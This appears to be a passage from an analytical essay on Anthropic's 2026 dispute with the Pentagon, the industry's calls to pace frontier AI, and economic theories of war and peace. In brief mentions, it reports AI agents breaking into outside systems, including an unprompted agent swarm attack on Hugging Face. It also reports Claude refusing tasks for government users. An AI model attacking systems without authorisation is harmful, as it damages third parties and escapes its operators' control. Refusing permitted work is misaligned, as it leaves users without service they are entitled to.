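The fair comparison is with Anthropic's revenue at the time, which was growing very fast. Its revenue for the first half of 2026 and its growth in the third quarter imply first-quarter revenue of about $4.7 billion, an annual pace of $18.8 billion. In the table, the finance chief's phrase "multiple billions" means at least $2 billion.

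| Business at risk | Executives' estimate | Share of revenue at the early-2026 pace |
|---|---|---|
| Existing and expected Pentagon contracts, lost at once | Over $150 million a year | 0.8% |
| All expected public-sector business in 2026 | Over $500 million a year | 2.7% |
| Total effect on 2026 revenue | At least $2 billion | 11% |

The $150 million is the direct loss, because the Pentagon was the customer. The public-sector figure also includes civilian agencies, which the president's order also covered. The executives thought this public-sector business could disappear if defence contractors cut ties too. Even if all of it did, three-quarters of a $2 billion loss would have to come from outside the public sector. This split is rough because the estimates mix annual contract values with revenue for one calendar year.

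Anthropic's finance chief, Krishna Rao, separately estimated that hundreds of millions of dollars in 2026 revenue came solely from work for the Pentagon and might be at risk. This is more than the 2025 agreement alone would suggest, probably because it includes sales through partners such as Palantir and contracts Anthropic still hoped to win. It would still be a small percentage of the company's revenue.

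The indirect losses came from customers who feared the government's reaction. Anthropic said the dispute had disrupted negotiations worth about $180 million with financial institutions. Another customer paused a $15 million contract, and a financial technology company cut a $10 million contract in half, blaming the "situation" with the Pentagon. If these cases don't overlap, about $200 million was at risk, more than the direct loss. More than 100 companies told Anthropic they were worried about being associated with it.

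A bank that builds no weapons may still care about the ban because it has clients that do, or because it worries that the next order will go further. Switching to another model can also be cheaper than checking every use of Claude for a link to the Pentagon. Rao's estimate of the total depended on how many customers would read the ban in its broadest sense.

The ban could have crippled Anthropic. Amazon, Google and Microsoft all do business with the Pentagon, and all three supply Anthropic with computing power. If Hegseth's order had forced them to choose between the Pentagon and Anthropic, Anthropic could have lost that computing power and the sales through Amazon and Google that bring in almost half of its revenue. Anthropic told customers that Hegseth had no authority to force that choice, and that the designation could cover only the use of Claude in Pentagon contracts.

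The estimates deserve some scepticism, because Anthropic was asking for urgent relief and had reason to stress the damage. Its quarterly revenue then more than tripled from the first quarter to the third. The ban did not stop the company's growth, though it could still have cost Anthropic billions, since revenue might have grown even faster without it. Harris and Cho report that public use of Claude surged after the dispute, so the publicity may have won Anthropic some customers while frightening others.

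Rao had also warned that investors could lose confidence and that raising money would cost more. In November 2026 Anthropic raised $81.3 billion in the largest initial public offering ever, according to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*. Its prospectus still listed the dispute as a risk. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, reports a warning that customers might delay purchases or demand extra protection in their contracts.

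### Two laws and two rulings

The Pentagon had relied on two laws, so Anthropic had to challenge it in two courts. Anthropic won in one and lost in the other.

| | Section 3252 | Section 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| What counts as a risk | An "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a system | "Any person" may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product |
| Court | Federal district court in California | Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit |
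| Ruling | 27 August 2026: unlawful | 25 September 2026: lawful, by two votes to one |
| Position in November 2026 | Permanently blocked | In force while Anthropic seeks a rehearing |

In California, Judge Rita Lin found that Anthropic did not meet the definition in Section 3252, a law on military purchasing. She also found that the government had illegally punished the company for criticising it and had denied it a fair chance to respond first. Part of her evidence was that the Pentagon kept negotiating right after the ban and told Anthropic that they were "very close". Lin thought officials were unlikely to do that with a company they believed would sabotage its software. She wrote that the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier, but not to impose such broad penalties.

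Section 4713 comes from a 2018 law on the security of technology that federal agencies buy. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains that the appeals court read "manipulate" as not requiring a bad motive, and so concluded that Anthropic had manipulated Claude by training it not to perform certain tasks. The majority also rejected the retaliation claim, finding that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing an essential contract term.

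The courts also seem to disagree about how much control Anthropic has over Claude. Lin treated it as undisputed that the limits on military use exist only in the contract and that the company cannot enforce them technically. The appeals court thought Anthropic could enforce them through training. According to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*, the majority noted that Claude had refused tasks for government users, and feared that a defence system might "fail to engage". One known set of refusals happened at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, a civilian agency using the commercial version of Claude. Those refusals are weak evidence about Claude Gov, although the Pentagon could reasonably worry about later versions.

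In dissent, Judge Karen Henderson wrote that the ruling would let the Pentagon force contractors to accept its demands or risk being labeled a national security threat. She thought Congress had meant the law for dangers such as foreign sabotage. Every major AI developer trains its models to refuse some requests, so the majority's reading of the law could apply to any of them, not just Anthropic, if the Pentagon decided that a refusal interfered with its work.

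Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case on 13 October. The administration opposed the request on 18 November, arguing that the case raised no legal question of broad significance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Until the court acts, contractors must not use Claude for work the order covers. An aircraft maker, for example, could use Claude for its airline business but not on a Pentagon radar project.

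Government customers outside the Pentagon kept buying. In October 2026 the General Services Administration, which negotiates purchases for federal agencies, agreed a 40 per cent discount on Claude for federal, state and local bodies. Business Today's *Despite Pentagon blacklist, Anthropic expands US government AI deal* reports Anthropic's estimate that the deal could save the government $1 billion. To save that much, agencies would have to spend about $1.5 billion after the discount, well above the $500 million in public-sector business that the executives had feared losing. However, the agreement requires no minimum spending.

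### Why Anthropic could refuse when its rivals agreed

Anthropic could afford to refuse because most of its revenue came from civilian customers. Losing $150 million a year did not threaten the survival of a company with annualized revenue of $18.8 billion. Palantir, which gets more than half of its revenue from governments, could hardly have taken the same risk. But Anthropic's civilian revenue also gave the government more to threaten, and most of the $2 billion or more that Anthropic feared losing did not come from Pentagon purchases.

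By 1 May 2026 the Pentagon had agreements with eight other companies for AI on classified networks. OpenAI accepted the "all lawful" wording and said its agreement also ruled out mass domestic surveillance and the use of its models to direct autonomous weapons. Its stated limits are close to Anthropic's, but they rely on existing law and Pentagon policy. Amodei objected that existing law is inadequate, so such an agreement would not have satisfied him.

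The Pentagon could punish Anthropic more easily because Anthropic's rivals had similar products. By mid-June the Pentagon had moved at least two-thirds of its AI work off Anthropic's models, according to Fortune (2026). If all the leading developers had insisted on the same two limits, officials would have had to accept them, do without the best models or try to compel a company to help. But each developer gains by dropping the limits once it expects another to do so, which makes a joint refusal hard to maintain.

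Others in the industry gave Anthropic some support in court. Employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief on its side in their personal capacities, and four technology trade associations also filed in its support. The associations' members could face similar treatment from the government, so this support doesn't show that other companies share Anthropic's views on weapons.

### Paying for the computers

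A developer that can't pay for its computing power may not be able to refuse much. In 2025 Anthropic spent $7.3 billion on computing and earned $4.6 billion in revenue. thezvi cites a Wall Street Journal estimate that Anthropic's cloud agreements alone will cost about $450 billion over the next seven to ten years, or $45 billion to $64 billion a year. At its latest pace, Anthropic's revenue is about $67 billion a year.

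Most of these agreements can't be cancelled. Anthropic must pay Google $111 billion, Amazon $110 billion and Microsoft $31 billion even if customers never use the computers. It can pay out of revenue if growth continues, but otherwise it will need money from elsewhere, and governments are among the few institutions that can provide it on this scale.

Anthropic is far from needing a rescue. It had about $132 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June 2026, and the November share sale raised another $81 billion. If all the proceeds went to the company, Anthropic could cover its cloud payments for three to five years without any revenue. Private investors have so far paid for its expansion, which also helps explain how it could risk a quarrel with the government.

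Cheaper borrowing could still be worth more to a developer than military sales. Some of Anthropic's debt trades at an interest rate of around 8.5 per cent, according to thezvi, because lenders see some risk that the company won't repay. If a government guarantee cut the rate on $10 billion of new borrowing from 8.5 to 5 per cent, the developer would save $350 million a year. The Pentagon agreement was worth at most $200 million over two years.

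The loans and guaranteed purchases that OpenAI requested in 2025 would have moved some of the risk from private lenders to the public. Such support can come with conditions. A government that guarantees a developer's debts has a say in its future, and the developer will find it harder to refuse officials who ask for fewer restrictions on military use.

### Investors who own both

Some investors in AI developers also have a stake in military business. Amazon and Google own shares in Anthropic and also work for the Pentagon. Andreessen Horowitz has backed both OpenAI and Anduril. People with money in a fund that tracks the largest US companies indirectly own shares in Lockheed Martin, Microsoft and Google's parent, Alphabet, usually without having chosen any of them.

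Phenomenal World's *Defense Dividends* (2026) argues that private investment in defence makes war more likely. In its account, slow growth in Western economies sends investors in search of reliable returns, while rising tension makes governments spend more on weapons. Private money therefore flows into defence, and governments change how they buy to suit these investors. Each bloc builds a separate military industry behind its own trade barriers. Returns come to depend on continued rivalry, so the article says that a stable world order conflicts with what investors want.

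There is good evidence that investors are putting more money into defence. Venture capital deals in defence technology rose from $27 billion in 2024 to $50 billion in 2025, and the value of asset managers' holdings in the arms industry has nearly tripled in a decade. Some investors also have access to government. Britain has promised a Defence Investors Advisory Group, with members from venture capital and private equity, to inform its military priorities.

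The argument that this raises the risk of war is much weaker. The growth in asset managers' holdings accelerated from 2022, the year Russia invaded Ukraine, and Phenomenal World itself says the invasion changed European investors' attitudes to arms. That is evidence that war attracts investment, but it doesn't show that investment causes war. Russia's arms industry is also mostly state-owned, so private investors' returns can't explain the invasion.

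Large investors often own shares in companies on several sides of a rivalry. BlackRock, the asset manager, is a major shareholder in Lockheed Martin and in Germany's Rheinmetall. A congressional committee found in 2024 that BlackRock and its competitor Vanguard had each provided about $1.9 billion to blacklisted Chinese military companies. Vickers similarly armed both Chile and Peru, but it sent salesmen to stir up orders, while an index fund buys whatever is in the index. Phenomenal World does not show that these funds lobbied for confrontation.

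Most of what such a fund owns would lose value in a conflict. In another invented example, a fund has 2 per cent of its money in arms makers and 30 per cent in AI and chip companies. If tension raises the value of the arms shares by 20 per cent and lowers the AI and chip shares by 5 per cent, the fund gains 0.4 per cent of its total value from the arms shares and loses 1.5 per cent from the others. A fund that holds only defence companies, such as the European one BlackRock announced in 2025, would gain without the offsetting loss. Phenomenal World's argument fits specialised investors like these, and the venture firms behind Anduril, much better than it fits large asset managers.

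The article also argues that AI companies turn to the military because their civilian business is not profitable enough. It cites an MIT study in which 95 per cent of organisations had made no return on generative AI. But that figure measures customers' returns, not developers' profits, and Anthropic made an operating profit in the second quarter of 2026. Phenomenal World also cites a forecast that worldwide military sales of AI will rise from $22 billion in 2025 to $101 billion in 2034. Even the 2034 figure is only about one and a half times Anthropic's current annualised revenue.

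The article warns, more plausibly, that if AI companies' value collapsed, governments might rescue them on national security grounds, much as they rescued banks after 2007. A developer with hundreds of billions of dollars in fixed payments would then depend on the state as heavily as an arms maker does. It would have good reason to persuade officials that the country could not do without it, and the rivalry with China would be an obvious argument.

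### How arms makers depend on the state

Classic arms makers depend on the state mainly because it buys from them. Phenomenal World notes that direct government contracts have traditionally financed the big American weapons companies. Arms makers also need export licences and security clearances, but those matter mostly because they allow more weapons sales. Lockheed Martin could not refuse the Pentagon on an important matter and then survive on its other customers.

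The dependence also protects the arms maker, as it did Northrop Grumman when the cost of Sentinel rose sharply. Anthropic had no such protection, even though Hegseth had praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" days before the ban.

An arms maker and its main customer usually both want a larger military budget. This is partly why the Nye Committee could not easily separate the munitions companies' influence from the War Department's own wishes. In the Anthropic dispute, by contrast, the supplier and the state were in conflict, and most of the pressure came from the government. Critics in the 1930s worried about firms that pushed governments towards war. An AI developer may instead go along with military plans it dislikes because it fears losing its civilian business, even if it stands to earn very little from the military.

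## How each industry treats international limits

A shipyard that builds cruisers loses money when governments agree to build fewer of them. In a hypothetical example, two countries each plan to buy ten cruisers, and each navy buys only from its own yard, which earns a profit of 1 per ship. A treaty that limits each navy to buying six cuts each yard's profit from 10 to 6. Neither yard benefits from the other's loss, because they never competed for the same customer.

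A limit on AI training could leave developers better off, because much of their training budget goes toward keeping up with one another. If every developer has to slow down, each can hope to keep its customers while spending less on its next model. Anthropic can't cancel most of the computing power it has ordered, but it could use it to serve customers and order less later.

The leading AI companies would gain most from international limits, which would make them harder to overtake. In *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, the newsletter writer Alberto argues that Anthropic and OpenAI already dominate the most advanced work and that others will struggle to catch up.

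Chip makers' incentives are closer to the shipyard's. A limit on training would cut demand for Nvidia's processors, and Nvidia would gain nothing from the money developers saved.

### The shipbuilders' man at Geneva

In 1927 the United States, Britain and Japan met in Geneva to negotiate limits on cruisers and other smaller warships, but failed to agree. Two years later William Shearer, an American propagandist, sued three shipbuilding companies, Bethlehem, Newport News and American Brown Boveri, for $257,655 in back pay. TIME's *Arson* reports his claim that he had spent sums "well up in six figures" to "break up" the conference.

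President Herbert Hoover was trying to start new naval negotiations at the time. In his *Statement on Disclosures of Propagandizing Against Naval Reduction* (1929), he said some of Shearer's propaganda aimed to create "international distrust and hate". He could not believe that the companies' directors had taken part, but he demanded an explanation.

Bethlehem's president, E. G. Grace, replied within days. He said that one of his managers, S. W. Wakeman, had joined the other companies in hiring Shearer as an observer at Geneva for $25,000, and that Bethlehem paid a third. The companies had also paid Shearer $7,500 to promote American merchant shipping. According to Grace, Wakeman thought he was paying only for information, and Shearer produced the propaganda on his own initiative. Grace said he first heard of the arrangement in December 1927, after the conference, and had it ended.

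That defence is not very convincing. Grace himself wrote that he soon discovered Shearer had been an active propagandist on naval policy for years. Wakeman could have found this out before hiring him.

The Senate told its Naval Affairs Committee to investigate, and a subcommittee held hearings from September 1929 to January 1930. According to the press report *BIG NAVIES*, the president of the New York Shipbuilding Corporation testified that the three companies had paid Shearer about $46,750 in all. That is $14,250 more than the two fees in Grace's letter. He also said that American shipbuilders had spent $143,000 trying to get the 1928 merchant shipping act passed, which is more than the companies paid Shearer. *BIG NAVY PROPAGANDA* reports that Bethlehem's chairman, Charles Schwab, called hiring Shearer "most unwise".

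Witnesses agreed that Shearer had been active at Geneva. According to the Poverty Bay Herald's *U.S. NAVAL SCANDAL* (1929), the journalist Drew Pearson testified that Shearer was often with the naval experts and seemed to be a real influence against goodwill between Britain and America. *AGAINST BRITAIN* describes a letter about Shearer's activities in which Viscount Bridgeman, who had been the minister in charge of the British navy, complained of "gross misrepresentation". Bridgeman had said that Britain would not dispute America's claim to a fleet as strong as its own, and someone had deliberately misreported this.

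It is doubtful whether any of this changed the outcome. According to *NAVAL PROPAGANDIST*, Shearer told the senators that he did not claim to have broken up the conference and that no American delegate had wanted it to fail. He had reason to play down his influence when senators were asking whether he had wrecked a peace conference, and to exaggerate it when suing for pay. He also had reason to exaggerate when writing to clients. *AMERICAN SHIPBUILDERS* describes a March 1929 letter in which he told one client, the president of Newport News, that a secret British document he had obtained had influenced the Senate's handling of a bill for fifteen cruisers.

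The governments also disagreed about cruisers. Britain wanted many light ones to protect its trade routes, while the United States wanted fewer and heavier ones. The same three governments agreed on cruiser limits in London in 1930, even though the shipbuilders still stood to lose orders. The 1930 agreement is an imperfect test of the companies' power, because by then the scandal had made it hard for them to campaign openly. The affair shows the shipbuilders' aims much more clearly than their effect on the outcome.

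### What AI companies have promised

In 2026 several AI companies publicly asked for limits. On 28 July employees of the leading developers published the letter *Pacing the Frontier*. It asks the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. The letter soon had more than 1,300 signatures. Fortune lists Anthropic's Dario Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta among the signers.

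OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter, as thezvi notes in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. This required very little of them, because the letter asks for the means to slow down later and does not commit anyone to doing so. In its endorsement, OpenAI said only that the world would need to pace AI "at some point in the future".

Amodei went further in September. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he wrote that developers must slow the rate at which they improve their models. He gave two reasons. AI had begun to speed up the building of better AI, and in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, the site that hosts open models, although nobody had asked them to. He proposed three steps:

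1. Each leading developer lets outside evaluators work inside the company with access like an employee's, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents.
2. Developers in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, including China.

Anthropic committed to taking only the first step on its own. Evaluators make it easier to check whether a company has slowed down, but they do not slow it down themselves. Amodei wrote that some kinds of coordination in the second step would be legally difficult and need government support. Competition law is an obvious obstacle, since rivals who agree to hold back their products can look like a cartel.

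Sam Altman agreed that the industry needed to pace frontier AI development and said that OpenAI would also adopt embedded evaluators, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Elon Musk, who leads xAI, wrote "Dario is right", but added that research was unlikely to slow and that companies could instead withhold new abilities from the public. ETV Bharat reported in September that Mark Zuckerberg had implied an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary, and had pointed to Meta's decision to delay its Muse model over safety and security concerns.

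Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November 2026, rejects a full pause as "both infeasible and undesirable" and outlines a law that would include a speed limit on AI improving itself. Developers would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to build better ones. Anthropic itself adopted a 14-day wait, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. It also postponed the start of training for its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks.

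| Company | What it committed to or did alone | What it left to others |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Embedded evaluators; a 14-day wait; a training delay of at least six weeks | A 60-to-90-day wait, which a law would impose on every leading developer; industry-wide limits; coordination with China |
| OpenAI | Embedded evaluators, following Anthropic | Pacing AI progress, which it expects the world to need at some point |
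| xAI | No specific step in Musk's reply | Any slowdown in research, which he thought unlikely |
| Meta | A delay to one model | Zuckerberg saw no need for a joint slowdown |

### Why neither firm slows down alone

A developer can sincerely want everyone to slow down and still refuse to go first. Here is another invented example, in which two firms, A and B, each choose whether to pace their work or to race:

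- Customers are worth 24 a year to the two firms together. Firms that move at the same speed get 12 each. If only one races, it gets 18 and the other gets 6.
- Racing costs a firm an extra 3 in computing power.
- Each firm that races makes a serious accident more likely. An accident would hurt both firms, through lost customers and emergency regulation, so each racing firm costs both of them 2 on average.

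If A races while B paces, A earns 18 − 3 − 2 = 13 and B earns 6 − 2 = 4. The table lists A's profit first.

| | B paces | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A paces** | 12, 12 | 4, 13 |
| **A races** | 13, 4 | 5, 5 |

If B paces, A earns 13 by racing and 12 by pacing. If B races, A earns 5 by racing and 4 by pacing. Racing earns A 1 more either way, and B faces the same payoffs, so both race and earn 5, though both would much rather pace and earn 12. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

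Any penalty for racing larger than 1 solves the problem. With a penalty of 2, a firm that races alone earns 11, so it does better to pace. *Coordinated Pausing*, a paper on how developers could jointly stop work when a model proves dangerous, describes four ways to organise such a pause: public pressure, an agreement among developers, a shared auditor and a legal duty. Public pressure would be enough in the example if a firm that raced lost customers or recruits worth more than 1. Amodei believes this pressure is strong. He says Anthropic asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them, and that those companies then take more interest in the same practices.

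International limits on AI won't work if a firm can race in secret. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes how inspectors under a Cold War missile treaty measured neutrons from warheads to tell a banned missile from a permitted one that looked identical from outside. No comparable test can show in advance that an AI system will cause harm. Evaluators embedded in AI companies could fill part of this gap, because they can at least see what a company is training.

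Suppose there is also a Chinese developer that has signed no agreement and keeps racing. It takes customers worth 4 from each American firm that paces and none from a firm that races, and it adds 2 to each firm's expected accident costs.

| | B paces | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A paces** | 6, 6 | −2, 11 |
| **A races** | 11, −2 | 3, 3 |

The two American firms still do better by pacing together, but now by only 3 each instead of 7. Cheating is also much more tempting, because a firm now gains 5 by racing, whatever the other does. A penalty that was large enough before would no longer work. If the Chinese developer could take more than 7 from each firm that paced, the two firms would earn more if both raced, and they would have no reason to want an agreement.

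How much a foreign rival can take depends on how far behind it is and how much computing power it has. This helps explain why Amodei asks for both limits at home and tighter export controls on chips. thezvi reports in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei backs three bills on chip controls and thinks America's lead is big enough to allow reasonable precautions. In the example, each firm loses 4 by pacing, and the controls reduce that loss.

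The same controls make the third step harder. If everyone slowed down while China went without the best chips, China would stay behind, so Beijing has no reason to accept such a deal. According to Alberto, the Chinese state newspaper Global Times called Amodei's proposal an attempt to curb China's AI development and preserve American dominance.

### Comparing the calls with the conduct

What a firm gives up is better evidence of its motives than what it publishes, because a firm that wants joint restraint and one that only wants good publicity might publish the same essay. Amodei says Anthropic held back its Mythos model from February to June 2026 and probably lost much of a lead of several months. The company has also postponed training its next model, delayed the full internal use of a frontier model and paused the general release of new ones. He says that no safety incident prompted the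 training delay, and that the delay let the company move staff to security work and fix more than 18,000 problems.

Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* gives Anthropic little credit for the training delay it announced in November. Nobody outside Anthropic saw the original training date, and Anthropic decides when it is ready to resume. The company's stock-market prospectus had already disclosed a delay of more than a month in October, so the November announcement was only partly new. Meanwhile, Anthropic kept selling new products, releasing Claude Opus 5.5 ten days after the first essay, and Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 ten days before its shares began trading.

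The prospectus also partly supports Anthropic. It warned that safety measures could slow the company relative to competitors and cost it revenue. As Tech Trenches concedes, a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk, so the delay was probably real.

The 14-day wait is a weaker sign. It is 16 to 23 per cent of the length Amodei wants the law to require, and it exempts work on safety or security. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, calls the offer so inadequate that it nearly leaves him speechless. He supposes that AI may need six more generations of Claude to reach the level he fears, in which case the waits would total 84 days. Amodei presents the rule as an experiment and says the wait may grow.

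The first step is also in doubt. thezvi reports that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has given evaluators the full access it promised, because both have trade secrets to protect. He still thinks the evaluators are doing some good.

Anthropic's lobbying is some evidence that it wants effective regulation. Amodei wants states to stay free to pass stricter rules than a federal law, and says that obeying the law should not protect a company from lawsuits. A firm that wanted only the appearance of regulation would ask for the opposite. But rules that slow everyone suit a company that is ahead, and Lawfare reports that start-ups dispute whether exemptions based on revenue spare them.

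Anthropic behaves much like firm A in the example, accepting small costs alone and asking governments to impose the larger ones on everyone. This is consistent with sincerity, but it also means Anthropic's restraint will stay small unless governments act. The shipbuilders had no similar reason to want a deal, because a cut in cruisers would have cost them orders even if every navy had complied.

### How far the companies moved their governments

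President Trump rejected the idea at first. Alberto reports that Trump answered Amodei's September essay by saying "whoever wins AI wins". After meeting Xi Jinping in Washington later that month, Trump said the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). The heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI had all endorsed pacing by then, but that had not persuaded him.

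The same summit did produce an agreement on AI. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) reports that the two governments set up a dialogue on the technology's risks and benefits and a channel for communicating about incidents. The White House announced it as a "Super Intelligence" dialogue, using Trump's preferred term, while Beijing called it an AI dialogue. The agreement was part of a wider package that included tariff cuts, according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline*.

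The channel may take time to become useful. In *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, told VOA that each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents, and that the two would then have to agree on how serious an incident must be before one tells the other. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thought the summit's limited results might already be close to the most that US-China relations allow.

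In November, before the next summit, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that the United States and China also expected to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) notes that the dialogue contains no commitment to slow AI development. When Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, they agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, Bessent said in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. He added that American developers still needed to keep their lead and that limits on chips would continue. The Chinese state news agency Xinhua described Xi's position more generally, reporting that he said the two countries should work together to keep AI under human control, according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control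 AI In Military Situations* (2026).

The next day Trump announced that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails" on AI. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) calls this a new move for Trump, who had insisted that regulation would help China. He did not say what the guardrails would be or when the two countries would negotiate them.

The companies' campaign may have contributed to both agreements, since the letter and the essay came first, but other events could also explain them. A run of incidents in which AI agents broke into outside systems had given both governments a reason to talk, regardless of what the companies said. KJZZ also reports that Trump was under pressure over growing technology outages, which had led him to replace the White House's cyber director. And neither government has accepted the companies' main request, for help in slowing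 AI down. Nvidia got more of what it wanted when it asked Trump to let it sell H200 chips to China, although he also had his own reasons to allow the sales.

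## Why commercial interests might restrain escalation

When its country is at war, an arms maker can keep filling orders and usually gets more of them, whereas an AI developer would probably no longer be able to buy chips. This difference is the main reason to think AI developers push states towards conflict less than Krupp or Vickers did. Political scientists have argued for decades about whether such losses restrain governments, and their theories help show which AI companies would want restraint and whether anyone would listen to them.

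### The capitalist peace

In "The Capitalist Peace" (2007), the political scientist Erik Gartzke argued that capitalism does more than democracy to explain why democracies rarely fight one another.

Gartzke compared pairs of countries, year by year, from 1950 to 1992 to find what predicted a militarised dispute, in which one state threatens, displays or uses force against another. His statistical model estimated the effect of each factor while holding the others constant. The factors included democracy, trade, income per person, how freely money could cross the countries' borders, and how similarly they voted at the United Nations (a rough sign of shared interests). Economic development, open markets and similar interests were all associated with fewer disputes. Once Gartzke accounted for them, democracy no longer seemed to matter.

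Gartzke and Lupu (2012), in *Trading on Preconceptions*, summarise three reasons why economic ties might restrain escalation. Ties bring states' interests closer together, so they have less to fight over. They let a country buy resources that it might otherwise seize. They also help both sides foresee the losses from a fight, which makes a bargain easier to reach. Open markets may also let a government show that it is serious without moving troops. If a leader repeats a threat after it has frightened investors, rivals learn that the leader is willing to accept economic losses.

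Investors can also make a leader back down. In April 2025 President Trump announced steep tariffs on most of the world. Share prices fell, followed by US government bond prices. On 9 April he suspended most of the increases for 90 days and said he had been watching the bond market. But the same day he raised tariffs on China further, and his officials told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell its H20 AI chip there. The US and China did not agree to cut their tariffs until May. Investors' alarm seems to have helped America's allies sooner than China.

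Other researchers have challenged Gartzke's statistics. Dafoe (2011), in *Statistical Critiques of the Democratic Peace*, argues that the finding about democracy depends on three questionable choices:

- The analysis left out observations from before 1966 and some that involved communist countries.
- It included controls for region.
- It handled the passage of time wrongly, which matters because two countries that have just clashed are more likely to clash again.

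Dafoe was defending the democratic peace, so his criticism doesn't settle whether open markets also help. But it makes the theory less reassuring about the United States and China, which can't rely on a democratic peace because they aren't both democracies.

Some research casts doubt on the effect of trade itself. Gartzke and Lupu cite a study by Ward, Siverson and Cao, who found no relationship between trade and conflict after accounting for geography and for the way one dispute draws in others. They also cite Keshk, Pollins and Reuveny, who found that conflict was more likely to affect trade than the reverse. One reason, James Morrow suggests, is that firms expect trouble and leave early. Anthropic's and OpenAI's lack of Chinese customers may likewise be both a result of the rivalry and a reason they would lose little if it got worse.

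It is easier to establish what AI companies would lose in a war than whether that loss would change a government's mind. In Gartzke's theory, peace also depends more on financial openness than on trade. Beijing still restricts the movement of capital, so the two countries may have less protection than the volume of their trade suggests.

### Why bankers dread war

Kirshner (2008) argues in *Appeasing Bankers* that bankers in particular dread war, because they value economic stability above all else and both wars and crises threaten it. A government at war borrows heavily and may print money, and the resulting inflation shrinks the real value of every loan a bank has made. The government may also stop money from leaving the country. Military orders can make up for such disruption at a steel mill, but not at a bank that has lent to the whole economy.

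The Falklands crisis of 1982 is a hard test of this theory because British bankers were political allies of the prime minister, Margaret Thatcher, and had strong political reasons to back her when Argentina seized the islands. Kirshner finds that they did not. Argentina also owed foreign banks billions of dollars, so the bankers had loans to worry about. They clearly preferred caution, but Thatcher sent the fleet anyway, and Britain went to war.

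Caution is also not always wise. Kirshner thinks French bankers between the world wars opposed an assertive foreign policy when the national interest seemed to require one. *Trade Wars, Sanctions and Business Appeasement* (Hawkins 2019) applies Kirshner's thesis to American companies and China. Someone who thinks Washington should confront Beijing could accept everything in this section and regard it as a criticism of the AI industry.

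The Nye Committee suspected that bankers had instead favored war. J.P. Morgan had arranged large loans to Britain and France during the First World War, and critics said its bankers wanted America to join so that the Allies could repay the loans. Both accounts can be true, because bankers can fear a war before it starts but badly need one side to win once they have lent to it.

AI developers that borrow to pay for computing power depend on lenders, who could demand higher interest rates during a crisis even if no fighting broke out. If a war scare added two percentage points to the rate on $10 billion of new borrowing by Anthropic, the company would pay an extra $200 million a year, as much as the maximum value of its 2025 Pentagon agreement.

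### The trade that leaders expect

Dale Copeland's 2015 book *Economic Interdependence and War* focuses on expected future trade rather than present trade. When leaders expect a trading relationship to keep providing what their country needs, they have good reason to stay at peace. If they expect to lose it, war can start to look attractive, even while trade is still heavy. The standard example is Japan in 1941, which depended on American oil. After the United States cut off the supply, Japan's leaders chose to attack before their reserves ran out.

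Copeland also describes a spiral in which a state that doubts its partner's reliability tries to depend on it less, the partner notices and does the same, and each step gives the other state more reason to worry.

McAllister, Fordham and colleagues (2016), in *Roundtable, Volume VIII, No. 11*, examine the evidence on whether commercial interests restrain escalation. Copeland studied 40 periods of crisis and war between great powers from 1790 to 1991 and reported that 86.7 per cent of cases supported his theory. No whole number out of 40 gives that percentage, but 26 out of 30 does, so he probably left out cases in which trade played little part.

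Benjamin Fordham, the most critical of the reviewers, objects that every period Copeland studied ended in a crisis or war. The book omits long peaceful periods, such as relations between Britain and the United States after their quarrel over Venezuela in 1895–96. If trade helped to keep that peace, Copeland's method could not detect it. Fordham also finds the cases uneven. Copeland counts the Cold War as eleven periods and the Napoleonic Wars as one, so the percentage depends partly on how he divided up history. Fordham still thinks the central idea is sensible: a country that fights would lose the trade it could have had later, and today's trade is only a rough guide to that.

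The prospect of future sales can also give companies a reason to want good relations. If Nvidia gave Jensen Huang's estimate of $50 billion a year from China a 20 per cent chance of coming true, that prospect would be worth $10 billion a year to it, slightly more than its licensed sales there at their October 2026 pace. OpenAI and Anthropic expect almost nothing from China, so they have very little reason of this kind.

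Both governments already seem to be in something like Copeland's spiral. Washington limits what China can buy and encourages chip factories to move to America, while Beijing turns away Nvidia chips that its own companies want. According to Copeland, the more dependent state's behaviour usually decides whether there is a war. China is the more dependent state for advanced chips, and every reduction in its expected supply leaves it with less to lose from a war.

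### What a war over Taiwan would cost

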